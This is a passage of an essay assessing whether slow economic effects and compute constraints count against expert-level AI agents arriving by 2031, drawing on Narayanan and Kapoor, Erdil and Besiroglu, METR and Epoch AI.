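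Narayanan and Kapoor compare software work to a sandwich. People decide what to build, then build it, then deliver it to users and take responsibility for it. AI mostly speeds up the middle step, building. If building takes half of an engineer's time and AI makes it instant, each engineer can produce at most twice as much. If customers then want twice as much software, the company still needs all its engineers, even though agents write all the code.

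Whether this reveals missing ability depends on why people still do the rest. If agents choose the wrong features or misunderstand customers, they lack an ability that a smarter-than-human agent must have. But the agents may not lack any such ability if companies keep people in charge because the law or their customers demand someone to hold responsible. Both reasons probably apply now. Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work suggest that missing ability still matters a great deal. Those tests measure agents directly, so they are better evidence than employment figures.

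Electric motors worked long before they produced large productivity gains, so it would have been a mistake to conclude from the productivity figures of 1900 that the technology didn't work. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, and the economic historian Paul David found that the productivity benefits took about forty years to appear fully. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant changing how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

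However, agents that really matched experts should spread faster than electric motors did. A motor can't fit itself into an old factory, whereas firms are already organised around people who work through computers, and a capable new employee becomes useful within months. If a company sold agents that it said matched experts, and its customers still found little use for them after three years, that would be good evidence that the agents were less capable than claimed.

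Economic figures also lag behind the technology. If firms take two years to make full use of a new model, the figures for late 2026 mostly reflect the models of late 2024. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks agents can handle grows about a hundredfold in two years. The slower adoption is, the less we can infer about today's agents from today's economy, so people who believe adoption takes decades have the least reason to treat small economic effects as evidence that agents lack ability.

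Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this mistake. They predict slow effects even if abilities keep advancing rapidly, so their view doesn't depend on whether a new model is disappointing or impressive. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, interest in their essay rose, and they told new supporters that they might have misunderstood it.

The missing economic value is still some evidence against early arrival. Suppose flat profit effects like those in McKinsey's survey are 90% likely if the gap is wide and 60% likely if agents will close it by 2031. Someone who had put the chance of agents closing it by then at 20% should lower that to about 14%. Anthropic's twelvefold revenue growth is a reason to raise the estimate again.

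### Whether progress needs the whole economy

A slowly changing economy could also delay smarter-than-human agents directly, if developers need that economy to change before they can build them. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had both worked at Epoch AI, defended this view in an April 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. They said that calling the coming change an "intelligence explosion" was like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, finance and law. They didn't think automated researchers in a few companies could produce the coming change on their own while the rest of the world stayed the same.

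Their view concerns AI's abilities as well as its effects. Major new abilities have come with enormous increases in compute, and they expected several more such increases to be necessary. If each further tenfold increase costs three times as much as the last, even after accounting for cheaper chips, spending that starts at 1% of world output rises to 3%, then 9%, then 27%. After that, compute can hardly grow faster than the economy and the efficiency of chips allow. If three more tenfold increases are enough, researchers can develop such abilities without an economic transformation, but if six are needed, AI first has to make the world much richer.

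The steam engine offers some support for this. James Watt's improved design needed a very accurate cylinder, and became practical only after John Wilkinson invented a machine for boring cannon that could also bore cylinders. Better engines depended on progress in another industry, much as AI depends on chip factories and power stations, which even clever software cannot build quickly.

Agents may also need experience that only wide use can provide. If they learn a profession by working in it, slow adoption will slow their learning, as it did for self-driving cars. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the long delay reflects how inefficiently current AI learns. Better learning methods could remove the delay, but nobody yet knows whether researchers can find them before agents are widely used.

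METR's findings at Anthropic count against the strongest form of the build-out view, because they suggest that AI has already sped up research considerably while the wider economy has hardly changed. But Anthropic's compute was also growing very quickly, so the findings don't show how far research could advance with a fixed stock of chips.

The strong form of the build-out view contradicts the claim about 2031. In 2025, Erdil and Besiroglu expected AI to take until about 2045 to replace remote workers completely. But they expected the economy to grow explosively after that. They therefore disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about the effects, even though both pairs are known for expecting slow change. Erdil's current forecast no longer contradicts the claim about 2031.

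### Where Narayanan and Kapoor stand now

Narayanan and Kapoor have not given a probability for any date. The AI Futures Project says it tried to get one from them and failed. But their recent statements are hard to read as a confident denial of early arrival. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. They think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes. For instance, AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless people find ways to speed them up.

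They also take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to measure it. They had frontier agents write research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between agents' performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He doubts that it would lead to superintelligence, because the main bottlenecks lie outside AI systems. But a smarter-than-human agent is an earlier milestone than superintelligence, and slow change in hospitals or courts wouldn't prevent a company from building such an agent.

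One of Narayanan's predictions could still amount to a denial. In September 2026 he wrote that even automating 100% of the tasks in most cognitive jobs would bring no sudden change, because people would still do the essential, hard-to-specify work between tasks. If people would do this work because agents can't, then the agents don't match experts at virtually everything, and he is predicting a lasting gap in ability. If people would keep the work to stay in control, as he thinks they should, the agents may already be good enough. Researchers could test the two readings by giving agents whole jobs in an experiment. The agents would fail under the first reading and succeed under the second, although employers still wouldn't hand the jobs over.

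In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) call some attempts to automate all human labour "deeply unpromising" on technical and economic grounds. Automating all labour would include nursing and plumbing as well as cognitive work, and it also depends on which work is worth automating. A smarter-than-human agent could therefore exist by 2031 even if they are right.
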